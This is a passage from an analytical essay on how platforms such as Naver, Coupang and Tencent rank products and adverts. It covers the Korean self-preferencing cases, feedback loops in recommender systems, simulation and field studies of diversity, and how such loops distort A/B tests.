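The Supreme Court also rejected the commission's claim that Naver had deceived shoppers, who expected an objective ranking. It held that a company may design its search around its own values and business strategy without explaining them in detail, as long as it does not deceive people. Naver had told users that the default order combined relevance, popularity and trustworthiness, and it let them sort by price, date or number of reviews instead. The court concluded that ordinary shoppers would not take the default order as a simple measure of which product was better.

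Most shoppers in the commission's later experiment with a test shop kept the default order, which casts some doubt on this view. The results came out eight months after the judgment, so the court could not have considered them.

### More exposure for Naver TV, and a shrinking share

The commission announced a separate fine of 200 million won over Naver's video search, compared with 26.5 billion won for shopping (later 26.6 billion). In August 2017, Naver had rebuilt the system so that keywords became very important to a video's rank. It gave its own video department a test version in advance and did not tell competing services about the change. In its documents for those competitors, it labelled the keyword field as for Naver only. Two years later, about 65% of Naver TV's videos had keywords, compared with around 1% or less of videos on the main competing services.

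Naver adjusted the metric without using a multiplier or a reserved place. The score counted keywords that anyone could in principle supply, but only one group knew that they mattered. In an internal review at the time, Naver staff described the keywords as a kind of indirect weight for Naver's own videos.

Naver also gave extra points directly to selected Naver TV videos. Within a week of the overhaul, the number of Naver TV videos at the top of the results rose by 22%, and the number of selected videos there rose by 43%. Yet according to Naver, Naver TV's market share kept falling while YouTube's kept growing. If so, the adjustment increased exposure but didn't start a loop strong enough to reverse the decline, perhaps because YouTube's viewers didn't need Naver to find videos. Without the adjustment, Naver TV might have lost viewers faster, and smaller Korean services such as Pandora TV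 and AfreecaTV could have suffered either way.

In November 2025, the Supreme Court of Korea reversed the part of this case that Naver had lost and sent it back as well (*2023두38219 시정명령및과징금납부명령취소*, 2025).

### After the ruling

Reactions to the shopping judgment were divided. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*, a commentary that presents the original case as misguided, reports that the commission's director for platform policy accused the court of moving backwards. It also quotes Yong Lim of Seoul National University, who thinks the commission can still win such cases after the judgment, but needs evidence about the particular platform and cannot rely on the structure of the market.

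Lawmakers and the commission jointly criticised the decision and backed new bills to regulate platforms, as MLex's *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling* reports. A new law could impose the duty of equal treatment that the court did not find in the existing one. But the United States has called Korea's plans for platform regulation a trade barrier, which makes such a law harder to pass.

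The shopping case returned to the Seoul High Court on 30 April 2026, according to *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* (Lee, 2026). The commission now has another chance to show what caused Smart Store's growth.

### Coupang's fixed places

Coupang also has two roles. It hosts about 210,000 outside sellers and competes with them by selling goods it has bought itself, including its own brands. KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation* (2024) reports that in June 2024 the commission accused Coupang of keeping at least 64,250 of its own products at the top of search results between February 2019 and July 2023. That many products can be at the top because each search has its own first page.

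Some products from Coupang's own brands jumped from outside the top 100 to first place, according to *Coupang fined 140 billion won for manipulating search results for private brands* (Kwon, Seok and Yeom, 2024). Coupang denied manipulating the algorithm and said its brands ranked high because customers preferred them.

If the commission is right about the fixed places, later sales cannot show whether customers already liked a product, because the places themselves would have raised sales. Records from before the jump are more useful. A product that customers already liked should have been selling well for its position, for example by turning an unusually high share of its few views into sales.

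There is a reasonable case for temporarily raising new products in the rankings. A new product has no sales, so it may rank below 100th however good it is, and the platform has to show it to learn whether people want it. But the platform should lower the product again if it sells poorly, and give outside sellers' new products a similar trial.

Coupang's own goods rose from about 60% of its sales at the end of 2019 to about 70% at the end of 2022. This is consistent with the commission's account, but it is weak evidence because Coupang was also investing heavily in Rocket Delivery, its next-day service, which gave customers another reason to choose the goods it stocked itself.

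Coupang also argued that a shop must be free to decide how it displays its goods. It buys these goods in advance, and said it would struggle to continue Rocket Delivery if it could not recommend them freely. After the decision, it cancelled the groundbreaking ceremony for a new warehouse in Busan. Fixing a product's position in the results helps a shop clear its stock, but this is a different defence from saying that customers prefer the product. If a product is placed at the top because the shop has too much of it, shoppers can no longer take its rank as a sign that other people liked it.

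### Reviews written by Coupang's staff

According to the commission, 2,297 Coupang executives and employees wrote 72,614 reviews of at least 7,342 products. That is about 32 reviews per person and just under ten per product. Coupang said the reviews were legal marketing that informed customers.

Staff reviews directly raise a product's ranking score if the score counts reviews or averages their stars. They can also persuade shoppers to buy, and those purchases enter the sales record as genuine sales. Deleting the reviews later would not remove these sales.

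Ten reviews help a new product more than an established one. In the Pólya urn, suppose products A and B each start with one ball, every sale adds a ball for the product sold, and ten staff reviews add ten balls for A. A then starts with 11 balls to B's one, and its final share averages 92%. If both products already had 100 balls, the same ten reviews would give A an average share of only 52%. Real rankings probably don't depend this heavily on reviews, but the difference explains why a company would concentrate on products with few reviews.

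The effect on the star rating fades sooner. If customers give a product four stars on average and ten employees give it five, the rating is 4.5 after ten customer reviews but only 4.01 after 990. By then the early rating may have brought in many of the 990 customers.

The commission said that sales of products with favourable staff reviews rose while sales of others fell. This does not isolate the effect of the reviews, because Coupang may also have ranked the same products higher. Comparing products in similar positions, with and without staff reviews, would be more convincing.

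### Coupang's appeal

The commission first announced a fine of 140 billion won, which later became 162.8 billion, about six times Naver's. It also referred Coupang to prosecutors, who indicted the company on 1 May 2025. They accuse Coupang of deceiving customers, so the part of the Naver judgment about what shoppers understood is more relevant to this case than the part about market growth.

Coupang's appeal against the fine was still before the court in June 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing*). The two sides disagreed about whether a ranking should reflect a platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality, and about how to interpret the Naver ruling.

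The ruling seems to help Coupang on the fixed places, since it allows a company to build its business strategy into a ranking, but it helps less on the reviews. A shopper who distrusts the default order can sort by price, but reviews written by staff would still affect sorting by number of reviews, one of the alternatives the court credited Naver with offering. Much may depend on whether shoppers could easily see who had written the reviews.

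## Recommender systems trained on the results of their own recommendations

Naver's staff set the 1.5 multiplier for past sales by hand. Many music, video and shopping services instead have such weights set by a *recommender system*, software that learns from users' past behaviour what to suggest to each person. The system scores every item for each user and recommends the highest-scoring ones. The platform adds users' responses to the training data and retrains the system on them every day, week or month. The updated system then chooses the next recommendations.

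Users also find things by searching, but each version of the system still partly determines what the next version can learn.

### An unseen song and a disliked one

In this invented example, a music service has five songs and counts clicks for a month.

| Song | Listeners who would click if they saw it | Times shown | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1,000 | 300 |
| B | 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| C | 30% | 100 | 30 |
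| D | 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| E | 30% | 0 | 0 |

If the service trains its system on click counts alone, song E looks the same as song D, although 30% of listeners would click on E and nobody wants D. Song C looks no better than song B. Recording how often each song appeared solves part of the problem, because it shows that C gets as many clicks per appearance as A. But the service still has no data on E, and retraining won't help until somebody sees that song.

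The design of an app affects how much a platform can learn. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video app that fills the screen with one video at a time. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for at least five seconds. The platform therefore knows that the user saw the other 280 or so and moved on, whereas an online shop cannot know whether a customer saw a product far down a page.

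### Five kinds of loop

Retraining is only one way a recommendation can affect later ones. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five types of loop by the part of the system that changes.

| Type of loop | What a recommendation changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the service | People who get poor recommendations leave |
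| Individual | What a user actually likes or believes | A reader's opinion moves towards the recommended news |
| Feature | What the platform records about a user | Viewing time depends on which videos the app showed |
| Model | Which examples enter the training data | Only recommended items get clicks |
| Outcome | The response itself | A user clicks on an item because it is at the top |

The song example is a model loop. The Korean shoppers who bought a more expensive product because it ranked first would produce an outcome loop if the shop trained its ranking on their purchases. Several types of loop can operate at once, and any of them can cause the same rise in clicks.

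Pagan and colleagues simulated each type of feedback loop with 1,000 users in two groups and a single video, which the system recommended to anyone whose predicted interest was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the sampling simulation, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and each newcomer was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the outcome simulation, the recommendation changed the chance of a click, and the system ended up misjudging users' real interest by about 0.2 in either direction.

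Feedback sometimes made the predictions more accurate. In the feature simulation, the system at first underestimated one group's interest by 0.2, and new clicks gradually corrected the error. Predictions in the model loop also became accurate, but much later for the less interested group, because the system seldom recommended the video to its members and so had little data on how they responded.

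### From early simulations to two years of shopping

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt argued in 2018 that training on data already influenced by recommendations makes users more alike and the recommendations less useful. In 2020, Mansoury and colleagues studied how this feedback loop amplifies bias. In both groups' models, small initial biases could grow into large imbalances. Many simulations have used star ratings, which people usually give once, or have tested only a few recommender systems, or have never retrained them. Newer work uses repeated purchases and plays, retrains the systems every month and compares many of them, though it takes part of its model of user choice from Mansoury and colleagues.

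*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (October 2025) covers shopping. In a later study from the same research group, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) added music and revised the main conclusion.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Amazon purchases | Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records |
| Size | 2,191 users, 1,561 product categories | Amazon: 1,021 users, 1,448 items. Last.fm: 366 users, 9,254 artists |
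| Recommender systems | 7 | 8 |
| Training data at each monthly update | The latest four months | Everything so far; after a year, the latest 12 months plus the initial data |
| Runs of each simulation | 3 | 5 |

Both studies begin with six months of real records and then simulate 24 months. Each simulated user buys or plays as many items on a given day as the real person did, so only the choice of items changes. The *adoption rate* is the probability that a user takes an item from the system's list of 20 recommendations. At a rate of 0.8, about eight choices in ten come from the list, and the user is more likely to pick higher-scoring items. The user makes the remaining choices from a separate set of 40% generally popular items, 40% items from the user's own history and 20% unfamiliar items picked at random.

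The systems range from simple to complex. ItemKNN recommends items that often occur together with a user's earlier choices. BPR and NeuMF learn a numerical profile of each user and item, and NeuMF does so with a neural network. LightGCN and SpectralCF treat users and items as a network of connections. The 2026 study also includes DeepFM and DCN-V2, which also use information such as age or product type.

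### More variety for each person and less in the market

The studies calculate two versions of the Gini coefficient, the measure Salganik and colleagues used for songs. The individual version measures how unevenly one user's purchases are spread across the items that user has bought, and the collective version measures how unevenly all purchases are spread across all items. One can rise while the other falls.

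Suppose four users make six purchases each. Without recommendations, each user buys a personal favourite five times and coffee once, and no two users have the same favourite. With recommendations, each user buys their favourite twice, coffee twice and vitamins twice.

| Product | Sales without recommendations | Sales with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four favourites | 5 | 2 |
| Coffee | 4 | 8 |
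| Vitamins | 0 | 8 |

Every user now buys three products instead of two, in equal amounts, so the individual Gini falls from 0.33 to 0. But all users add the same product and buy more of the same coffee, so the collective Gini rises from 0.19 to 0.33, and the two best-selling products account for 67% of sales instead of 42%.

The 2025 study found this pattern for most systems. Between no adoption and full adoption, the individual Gini fell by 11% with LightGCN and by 35% with NeuMF. Collective diversity fell most with LightGCN, by 28%. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and at full adoption no category below 20th place gained any purchases in two years. The overlap between different users' purchases rose by 110% with LightGCN but fell by up to a third with NeuMF, which was also the most accurate of the seven systems. So a platform does not always have to give up accuracy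 to avoid concentration.

The 10% of users who bought the least saw almost no change in variety under either system. According to the study, the systems had too little information about these users to recommend anything useful.

In the 2026 study, SpectralCF produced the largest change on the Amazon data, raising the collective Gini from 0.71 to 0.95. When the adoption rate under this system rose from 0.2 to 0.8, coffee purchases rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. In music, individual listening became much more even with every system, but the collective Gini changed little. The top tracks gained plays mainly from people who already listened to them.

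Item coverage, the share of the catalogue that a system recommends to anyone, seems to explain much of the difference between systems on Amazon. In the initial tests, the three systems that concentrated demand most, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, covered only 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5% of the items, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. SpectralCF's 1.7% is about 25 items, so any variety it added to one user's purchases came from the same 25 items as everybody else's. Coverage is a poorer guide for music, where SpectralCF had the highest coverage, but ItemKNN did more to bring new listeners to obscure artists.

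### Does variety fall as the loop continues?

These results compare different adoption rates at the end of the two years. Barlacchi and colleagues also followed each simulation month by month and found that the individual Gini rose steadily in both domains at every adoption rate. They conclude that recommendations make consumption more varied at first, but that the feedback loop then gradually narrows it.

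The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow if "the feedback loop" means the recommender system. The study included an adoption rate of zero, at which users ignore recommendations. If variety also falls at that rate, something other than the recommender must be causing it. An obvious candidate is the model of user choice, which draws 40% of the options from the user's own past, so simulated users form habits even without recommendations. The evidence on the recommender itself comes from comparing adoption rates, and users who relied on it more usually had more even consumption.

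The measure may also create part of the trend. Suppose a user has bought ten products once each, which gives a Gini of 0. The user then buys five new products and five more packets of coffee, one of the original ten. The Gini over the whole history rises to 0.23, so by this measure the user's diversity has fallen, even though the user has tried five new products. Counting new items each month would avoid this problem.

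The collective Gini also rose over time, but more and more slowly. This slowdown resembles a loop strength γ below 1, but it could equally occur because the coefficient cannot exceed 1, so a system already at 0.95 has little room to rise.

### Where the platform can intervene

A platform's most basic decision is which response to count as success. Suppose an app shows two videos 1,000 times each. The first gets 200 clicks and 40 completed views, and the second gets 100 clicks and 80 completed views. Training on clicks favours the first video by two to one, while training on completed views favours the second by the same ratio. The short-video app that Luo and colleagues studied predicts several responses, including viewing time, likes and shares, and combines them with weights that depend on its business goals, so changing those weights is a metric adjustment.

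The platform can also change the loop strength γ by changing how much popularity counts. If each update uses only the newest data, as in the example of two equal sellers, retraining more often mainly speeds up the loop, unless it also changes γ. With γ at 1.2 and a ten per cent advantage, the favoured seller reaches a 92% share after ten updates, which takes ten months with monthly retraining and ten weeks with weekly retraining. With γ at 0.5, the share settles at the same level on either schedule. The 2025 simulation study left the effect of retraining frequency for later work.

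#### Playlists and paid promotion

Platforms also promote items directly. *Platform Power Struggle*, by Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, found that a place on one of Spotify's new-music playlists has a large causal effect on a song's streams. Compared with playlists run by the major record labels, Spotify's own playlists promoted new independent songs more than the songs' later success justified. Independent labels were therefore favoured sellers, and their share of new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020.

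UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* describes a study by Wlömert, Papies and van Heerde of 200,455 cases in which a song joined a single Spotify playlist and later left it. Compared with similar songs, streams rose by 8.5% during the listing and remained about 4% higher afterwards. Songs with little previous playlist exposure gained 14.6%, while the most widely exposed ones gained only 3.4%. But curators choose the songs, and some may have been about to become more popular anyway. It is also impossible to tell from the streams whether Spotify recommended the songs more often afterwards or listeners remembered them.

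With Discovery Mode, artists and labels pay for promotion by accepting lower royalties on the resulting streams. Spotify's *Discovery Mode* page cites statistical modelling in which artists gained 50% more saves and 37% more followers in the first month. If Spotify trains on saves, the extra saves could keep a song in recommendations after the campaign, but the company's figures do not show whether this happens. Spotify's *Understanding your Discovery Mode performance report* says that long-term measures stop updating 14 days after a campaign and that other marketing may affect the results.

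Such a scheme can cost even the seller it favours. *Dance to my Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that a label whose music the platform already favours may accept lower royalties only to stop a competitor from buying its position. The label would be paying to avoid falling behind, as Kakao's drivers were when most taxis had joined the franchise.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

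The best evidence on how a temporary boost affects later recommendations comes from an experiment on a short-video app. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m. from 29 April to 6 May, it added a fixed bonus to these clips' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus did not guarantee that a clip would appear, and it ended for each user once they had been shown one.

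Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. As intended, the boost led to more users receiving a reminder, 18.5% of the treated users against 2.3% of the control group. But it failed at its official purpose. Treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app late at night and 2.18% more overall during the campaign week, and their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended. Their later recommendations also gave more weight to related content, such as celebrity entertainment.

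Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrities. It rarely showed them celebrity videos, so it rarely received evidence that could correct the estimate. The reminders produced that evidence, and the system then changed what it recommended. The same thing would happen in the song example if someone finally showed song E to listeners.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign must have caused the lasting difference between the groups, unless the difference arose by chance. It is harder to know which loop was responsible. The reminders may have revealed an existing taste, as Luo and colleagues argue, or created a new one, which would be an individual loop. Either would lead to more celebrity videos in the feed. The effects differed with users' earlier exposure, which supports the first explanation, but people who had seen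 few celebrities might also be the easiest to interest in them.

The size of the effect is also surprising. The study's main method averages over everyone in the treatment group, but the boost showed a reminder to only about 16% more users. If the 14.75% is such an average, each additional viewer's late-night use rose by an amount equal to about 91% of the average user's late-night use. These viewers were probably already heavier night-time users, so the increase was smaller relative to their own usual use. It is still large for one short clip, which suggests that the recommendations that followed had more effect than the clip itself.

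*Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) describes a one-month live experiment with a more conventional boost, in which a large platform reserved a slot for new items. More of these items went on to attract clicks after leaving the slot. A short promotion can therefore have effects well after it ends, although neither experiment shows that the gain would be permanent.

### What the simulations can say about real platforms

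Researchers usually test a recommender system by hiding some past choices and checking whether the system predicts them. Unlike this test, simulations can include the feedback loop between a system's recommendations and the data it is later trained on. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite a survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on past data without updating the model. They also point to simulations in which a correction for bias worked at first but failed after repeated retraining.

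The simulations are much harder to use as evidence about Amazon itself. The "items" in the 2025 study are product categories such as vitamins, so the results do not show whether sales within a category concentrate on one brand or seller. The starting data also come from people who had seen Amazon's real recommendations. An adoption rate of zero therefore does not reproduce a world without recommendations, and Amazon's system may have helped form some of the habits that the simulation treats as users' own taste.

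Simulated users also cannot reject a bad list. At full adoption they buy something from the list every time, and the system learns from the purchase as if it had made a good suggestion. Real users can choose not to buy, return the product or leave the site, which would dampen the feedback. The simulation omits these responses, as well as prices and brand loyalty, so it probably exaggerates how far a poor system could concentrate demand. Many of the largest figures also compare no adoption with full adoption, and few real users are likely to be at either extreme.

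Even the two studies by the same group disagree somewhat about Amazon. In the 2025 study, the individual Gini fell steadily as adoption rose, by up to 35%. In the 2026 study, the change was mild, and with some systems the Gini first rose slightly. The later study used fewer users, a different set of systems and a longer period of training data, and it is unclear which of these caused the results to differ.

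Experiments on real platforms give mixed support to the 2025 study's finding that individual variety rises while collective variety falls. An earlier field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a shopping site found the same pattern. But Holtz and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify increased listening while making each user's choices less varied and the differences between users larger. This is nearly the opposite of LightGCN's effect in the simulated shop. Differences between podcasts and groceries, or between Spotify's system and LightGCN, may explain the conflicting results, but either way a result from one domain is a poor basis for predictions about another.

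Another difficulty is that effects may take time to appear. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) combines a simulation with a field experiment on a platform for one-off work shifts. A new algorithm was meant to fill more shifts in active job listings by recommending those listings more often. Within a month the recommendations had clearly shifted, but the experiment detected no increase in filled shifts. In the simulation the benefit comes later, once workers have added more of these employers to their lists of favourites. The same may be true on the platform, but the study notes that it is hard to say how much calendar time one simulated round represents. Until that is known, the lack of an increase after a month, or even a year, cannot count as evidence against the simulation.

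## Tencent's advert scores and the experiment that a feedback loop misled

Random assignment made it possible to tell what the sleep-reminder campaign had caused, but it is less reliable when a feedback loop connects the groups in an experiment. Tencent, a Chinese internet company, tested a new way of correcting the scores that rank its adverts. Simulations favoured the new method, but a live experiment suggested that it would cut sales from the adverts by about a fifth. In *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024) conclude that a feedback loop distorted the experiment's result.

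### Correcting predictions that are usually too high

Tencent's system predicts the result each advert would get if a user saw it, such as a click or a purchase, and ranks adverts by these predictions. The adverts with the highest predictions tend to be ones the system has overestimated. If 100 adverts are equally good, for example, the top one is there only because of an error in its favour. The problem is worst for adverts with few views.

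Tencent therefore keeps two running totals for each advert during the day, one of predicted results and one of actual results. If the actual results are ahead, it raises the advert's score, and if they are behind, it lowers the score. The adjusted score is the raw score multiplied by a factor λ, which starts each day at 1. If s is the predicted total divided by the actual total, λ is below 1 when s is above 1, and above 1 when s is below 1. (The paper's printed formula for s contains no actual results, but its description in words is clear.)

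This metric adjustment should make scores more accurate, but it also reacts to chance. Suppose the system correctly predicts that an advert will average four clicks in its first hour. About 24% of the time, the advert will get two or fewer by chance, and the system will then treat its correct prediction as at least double what it should be. Tencent found that λ swung so much that it could hurt performance. Its new method kept λ closer to 1, so the same click record led to a smaller correction.

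### Pacing in symbols

The study's mathematical model describes a related adjustment called *pacing*. An advertising platform often bids in auctions on an advertiser's behalf and scales each bid by a pacing multiplier. *Statistical Inference and A/B Testing for First-Price Pacing Equilibria* (2023) explains that the platform aims for a multiplier at which the advertiser spends exactly its budget, or leaves the bids unchanged if the budget would last anyway. A shop can similarly slow the sales of a product that is running out.

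| Symbol | Meaning | Example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| ê | Raw score | Predicted chance of a sale |
| S | Accumulated state | Units sold so far |
| r = Ψ(S, ê) | Adjusted score | The prediction, lowered if the product has already sold a lot |
| I | Selection (1 or 0) | Whether the shop shows the product |
| e | Actual result if selected | Whether the customer buys |
| O = I × e | Recorded result | A sale, which increases S |

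Ψ is the platform's adjustment rule. The model allows any rule under which a higher ê never lowers the adjusted score, r, and a higher S never raises it. The platform selects the sellers with the highest r. Each sale increases S, which tends to lower r, so this is a damping loop.

### Merging two rankings

Most online experiments, or *A/B tests*, randomly divide users into a treatment group, which gets a new feature, and a control group, which doesn't. A *seller-side* test divides sellers or adverts instead. Platforms need such tests to evaluate changes that affect only sellers, such as a new sales dashboard, or to find out whether a change makes sellers stay.

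Sellers compete for the same places, so one seller's treatment affects another's results. This is called *interference*. When a platform tests a boost on half of its new adverts, those adverts overtake the other half. The test exaggerates the benefit of boosting all new adverts, because then none would gain this advantage over the others.

*Counterfactual interleaving* is meant to solve this problem. Ha-Thuc and colleagues at Facebook proposed it in 2020, and *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* (2021) developed it further. The platform ranks all adverts twice, once with the old method and once with the new one. Each control advert takes its position from the old ranking, and each treated advert takes its position from the new one. Adverts in neither group fill the remaining positions.

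Suppose six adverts, A to F, have scores of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. The new method adds 2.5 points to new adverts, which are C, D and F. D is in the treatment group and F in the control group.

| Place | Old method for all | New method for all | Merged list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A |
| 2 | B | A | B |
| 3 | C | **D** | **D** |
| 4 | D | B | C |
| 5 | E | F | E |
| 6 | **F** | E | **F** |

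A simple test that boosted only D would move it from fourth place to second. In a full launch, C would get the boost too, so D would be third, which is where the merged list puts it.

If C were in the control group, C and D would both be assigned third place. Ha-Thuc and colleagues' method decides such conflicts at random and moves the loser down. Wang and Ba (2023) show in *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* that equal odds can be unfair when the groups differ greatly in size. If 95% of items are in the control group, they are assigned nearly every top place, and the few treated items rarely get the places they should have. Tencent put 10% of adverts in each group, so a treated and a control advert would be assigned the same place only about 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

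### Two rankings, but only one history

Zhu and colleagues prove that interleaving gives the right answer on average when there are no feedback loops. With pacing, it underestimates a positive effect. Their proofs ignore conflicts over places and assume that the change affects every seller in the same direction.

| What the new feature changes | Simple test, no loop | Interleaving, no loop | Simple test, pacing | Interleaving, pacing |
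|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well items perform once shown | Correct | Correct | Too low | Too low |
| How the platform ranks them | Biased | Correct | Unclear | Too low |

In one case, the simple test's overall error is unclear because two errors work in opposite directions. Boosted sellers overtake others, which makes the effect look too large, but pacing then slows the boosted sellers down, which makes it look smaller.

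Interleaving fails because it computes both rankings from the same sales history, which comes from a market where both methods were running. Suppose a new method makes products sell faster, and by midday each treated seller has sold 120 units and everyone else 100. The platform now ranks all sellers by the new method to find the treated sellers' places. Since they have sold more than their competitors, pacing moves them down. After a full launch, the competitors would also have sold about 120 units, and the treated sellers would not lose places. In the ranking by the old method, the control sellers gain places because pacing moves the treated sellers down. Both errors make the difference between the groups look smaller.

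### The result at Tencent

In Tencent's experiment, the new method appeared to do badly on every measure.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising cost | −23% | −34% to −12% |
| Views | −27% | −38% to −15% |
| Value of merchandise sold | −21% | −34% to −9% |

None of the intervals includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The estimates imply that sales per view rose by about 8% (0.79 divided by 0.73), though the intervals are too wide to confirm this. So the treated adverts' main problem was that fewer people saw them, and they may have done no worse once shown.

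According to Zhu and colleagues, the new method made smaller corrections, which left the treated adverts with higher scores and therefore a record of greater overestimation. That record then counted against them in both rankings.

In this invented example, all adverts are identical, with a raw score of 60 but an actual value of 30. The old method lowers the raw score by the percentage by which past predictions exceeded results, and the new method lowers it by half that percentage. Under the old method, scores settle at 40, which is 33% above the actual value and so leads to a 33% cut from 60. Under the new method, they settle at 45, which is 50% above the actual value and so leads to a 25% cut.

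| | Treated advert, 50% too high | Any other advert, 33% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the new method's ranking | 45 | 50 |
| Score in the old method's ranking | 30 | 40 |

The treated adverts' positions come from the first row, where they rank behind all their competitors. The control adverts' positions come from the second row, where they are tied with most competitors and ahead of the treated adverts. After a full launch, every advert would score 45, so none would be behind.

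The theorems about pacing would not predict a loss like this on their own. In a large market, pacing can shrink a treated seller's gain to nothing but cannot turn it into a loss, because if the seller's sales fell back to those of an identical control seller, pacing would no longer hold the treated seller back more than the control. Tencent's correction can cause a loss because it depends on the ratio of predicted to actual results. An advert that gets fewer views keeps the same ratio, so losing views does not restore its score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the correction differs slightly from their pacing model but expect similar results.

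#### Scoring both groups by the same method

As a check, Zhu and colleagues propose scoring the treated and control adverts by the same method and comparing the averages. Because the groups are random, the averages should be about equal unless the experiment itself has changed the adverts' records.

The Tencent team calculated the average λ under the new method for the treated adverts, the control adverts and the rest. The three averages were nearly identical early in the day, but the treated group's was clearly lower by the end of the day. This is good evidence that the comparison was unfair to the treated adverts. It doesn't show how much of the 27% loss of views came from this unfairness, or that the new method was better.

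The evidence for the new method comes mainly from the simulations. The paper also cites A/A tests, but these give both groups the same method, so they cannot show that one method beats another. It reports no full launch that could settle the question. Comparing morning and evening results would have helped, because λ restarts at 1 each day and the distortion should be smallest in the first hours. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because it requires the platform's internal scores.

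### What changes in a reinforcing loop

The theorems assume that past success never raises a seller's score, so they do not cover reinforcing loops like the one through Naver's sales index. The underlying problem remains, because each seller's history still comes from a market that mixes treated and untreated sellers. But the error probably goes the other way, because if past sales raise the score, treated sellers get further ahead of untreated ones, and this lead would disappear if every seller had the new feature. In the example of two equal sellers with γ = 0.5, a ten per cent advantage for A alone gives A long-run odds of 1.21, while the same advantage for both leaves the odds at 1. The same-method check should still work, but the treated group's average would drift up.

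Some reinforcing loops need many participants to start, so a small test can understate the benefit. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, give the example of new content that would become popular only if enough people saw it. Creators may also not adapt to a ranking that applies to few users. Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, describe a new thumbnail format that made no significant difference in tests before two separate launches, but results improved after both. Creators had updated their thumbnails in the meantime, which may explain the change, but the paper gives no figures and other things may have changed after the launches.

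### When both groups train the same model

A test on users avoids competition between treated and untreated sellers, but the two groups of users can still affect each other through training data. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, gives the example of a video app that tests a ranking with more weight on viewing time. The treated users see more long videos. If the app trains its prediction models on everyone's data, the control users' recommendations change too.

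Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*, a term from an earlier version of the paper by Holtz, Brennan and Pouget-Abadie. They found signs of it in a test where a large recommender system promoted recently published content in randomly selected countries. Consumption of such content also rose in control countries, and rose more where users watched or read similar things to users in the treated countries. This is only a correlation, but shared training data would produce this pattern.

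The error can make the worse algorithm look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, consider a platform that recommends cleaning companies. One algorithm always recommends the company with the best average rating so far. On its own, it can drop a good company after one unlucky rating and never correct the mistake. The other algorithm sometimes tries different companies, which leaves fewer of its customers satisfied but corrects such mistakes. If the two share data, the first algorithm learns from these trials without running any itself, and does better in the test. If the platform then used only the first algorithm, there would be no more trials to learn from.

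Li and colleagues suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more users. If overall results get worse, the test has probably picked the wrong algorithm. They also prove that the comparison stays correct if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much.

#### Separate, weighted and filtered data

Training each group's model only on its own data would solve this, but each model would have less data. Si proposes training both models on all the data, with different weights for each model. Suppose the groups are equally large, and long videos make up 30% of the treated group's data and 10% of the control group's, so they make up 20% of the combined data. Weighting long videos by 1.5 and other videos by 0.875 restores the treated group's 30%, while weights of 0.5 and 1.125 restore the control group's 10%. The platform estimates these weights by training another model to predict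 which group each record came from.

Si tested these methods in simulations with 1.28 million users each. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos. It also shows how often a standard statistical test found a difference between two identical algorithms, which should happen about 5% of the time.

| Training data | Average error, half of users treated | Average error, 20% treated | False alarms |
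|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1.8 points | 1.7 points | 4% |
| Separate | −0.3 points | −1.9 points | 94% |
| Weighted | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 45% |

Weighting nearly removes the average error, but a platform can't rely on the usual statistical test, which gives false alarms 45% of the time even with weighting. Two models trained on different data can differ by chance, and the test doesn't account for this.

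Evidence from live systems is scarcer. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) compared several models at Dable, a Korean advertising company, with a reference model that had learned only from its own adverts. The reference model's average cost per click was 19.58 in local currency, compared with 9.73 for a model trained on shared data and 10.74 for one trained on separate data. The model closest to the reference, at 20.02, used shared data but left out the other model's records from auctions in which that other model had bid more. However, the comparison covered one advertiser for three days, and the intervals for the reference model (13.33 to 32.16) and the shared-data model (5.95 to 20.08) overlap. The reference model had also learned from earlier days than the others, so a change in the market could explain part of the gap.

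#### Separate markets

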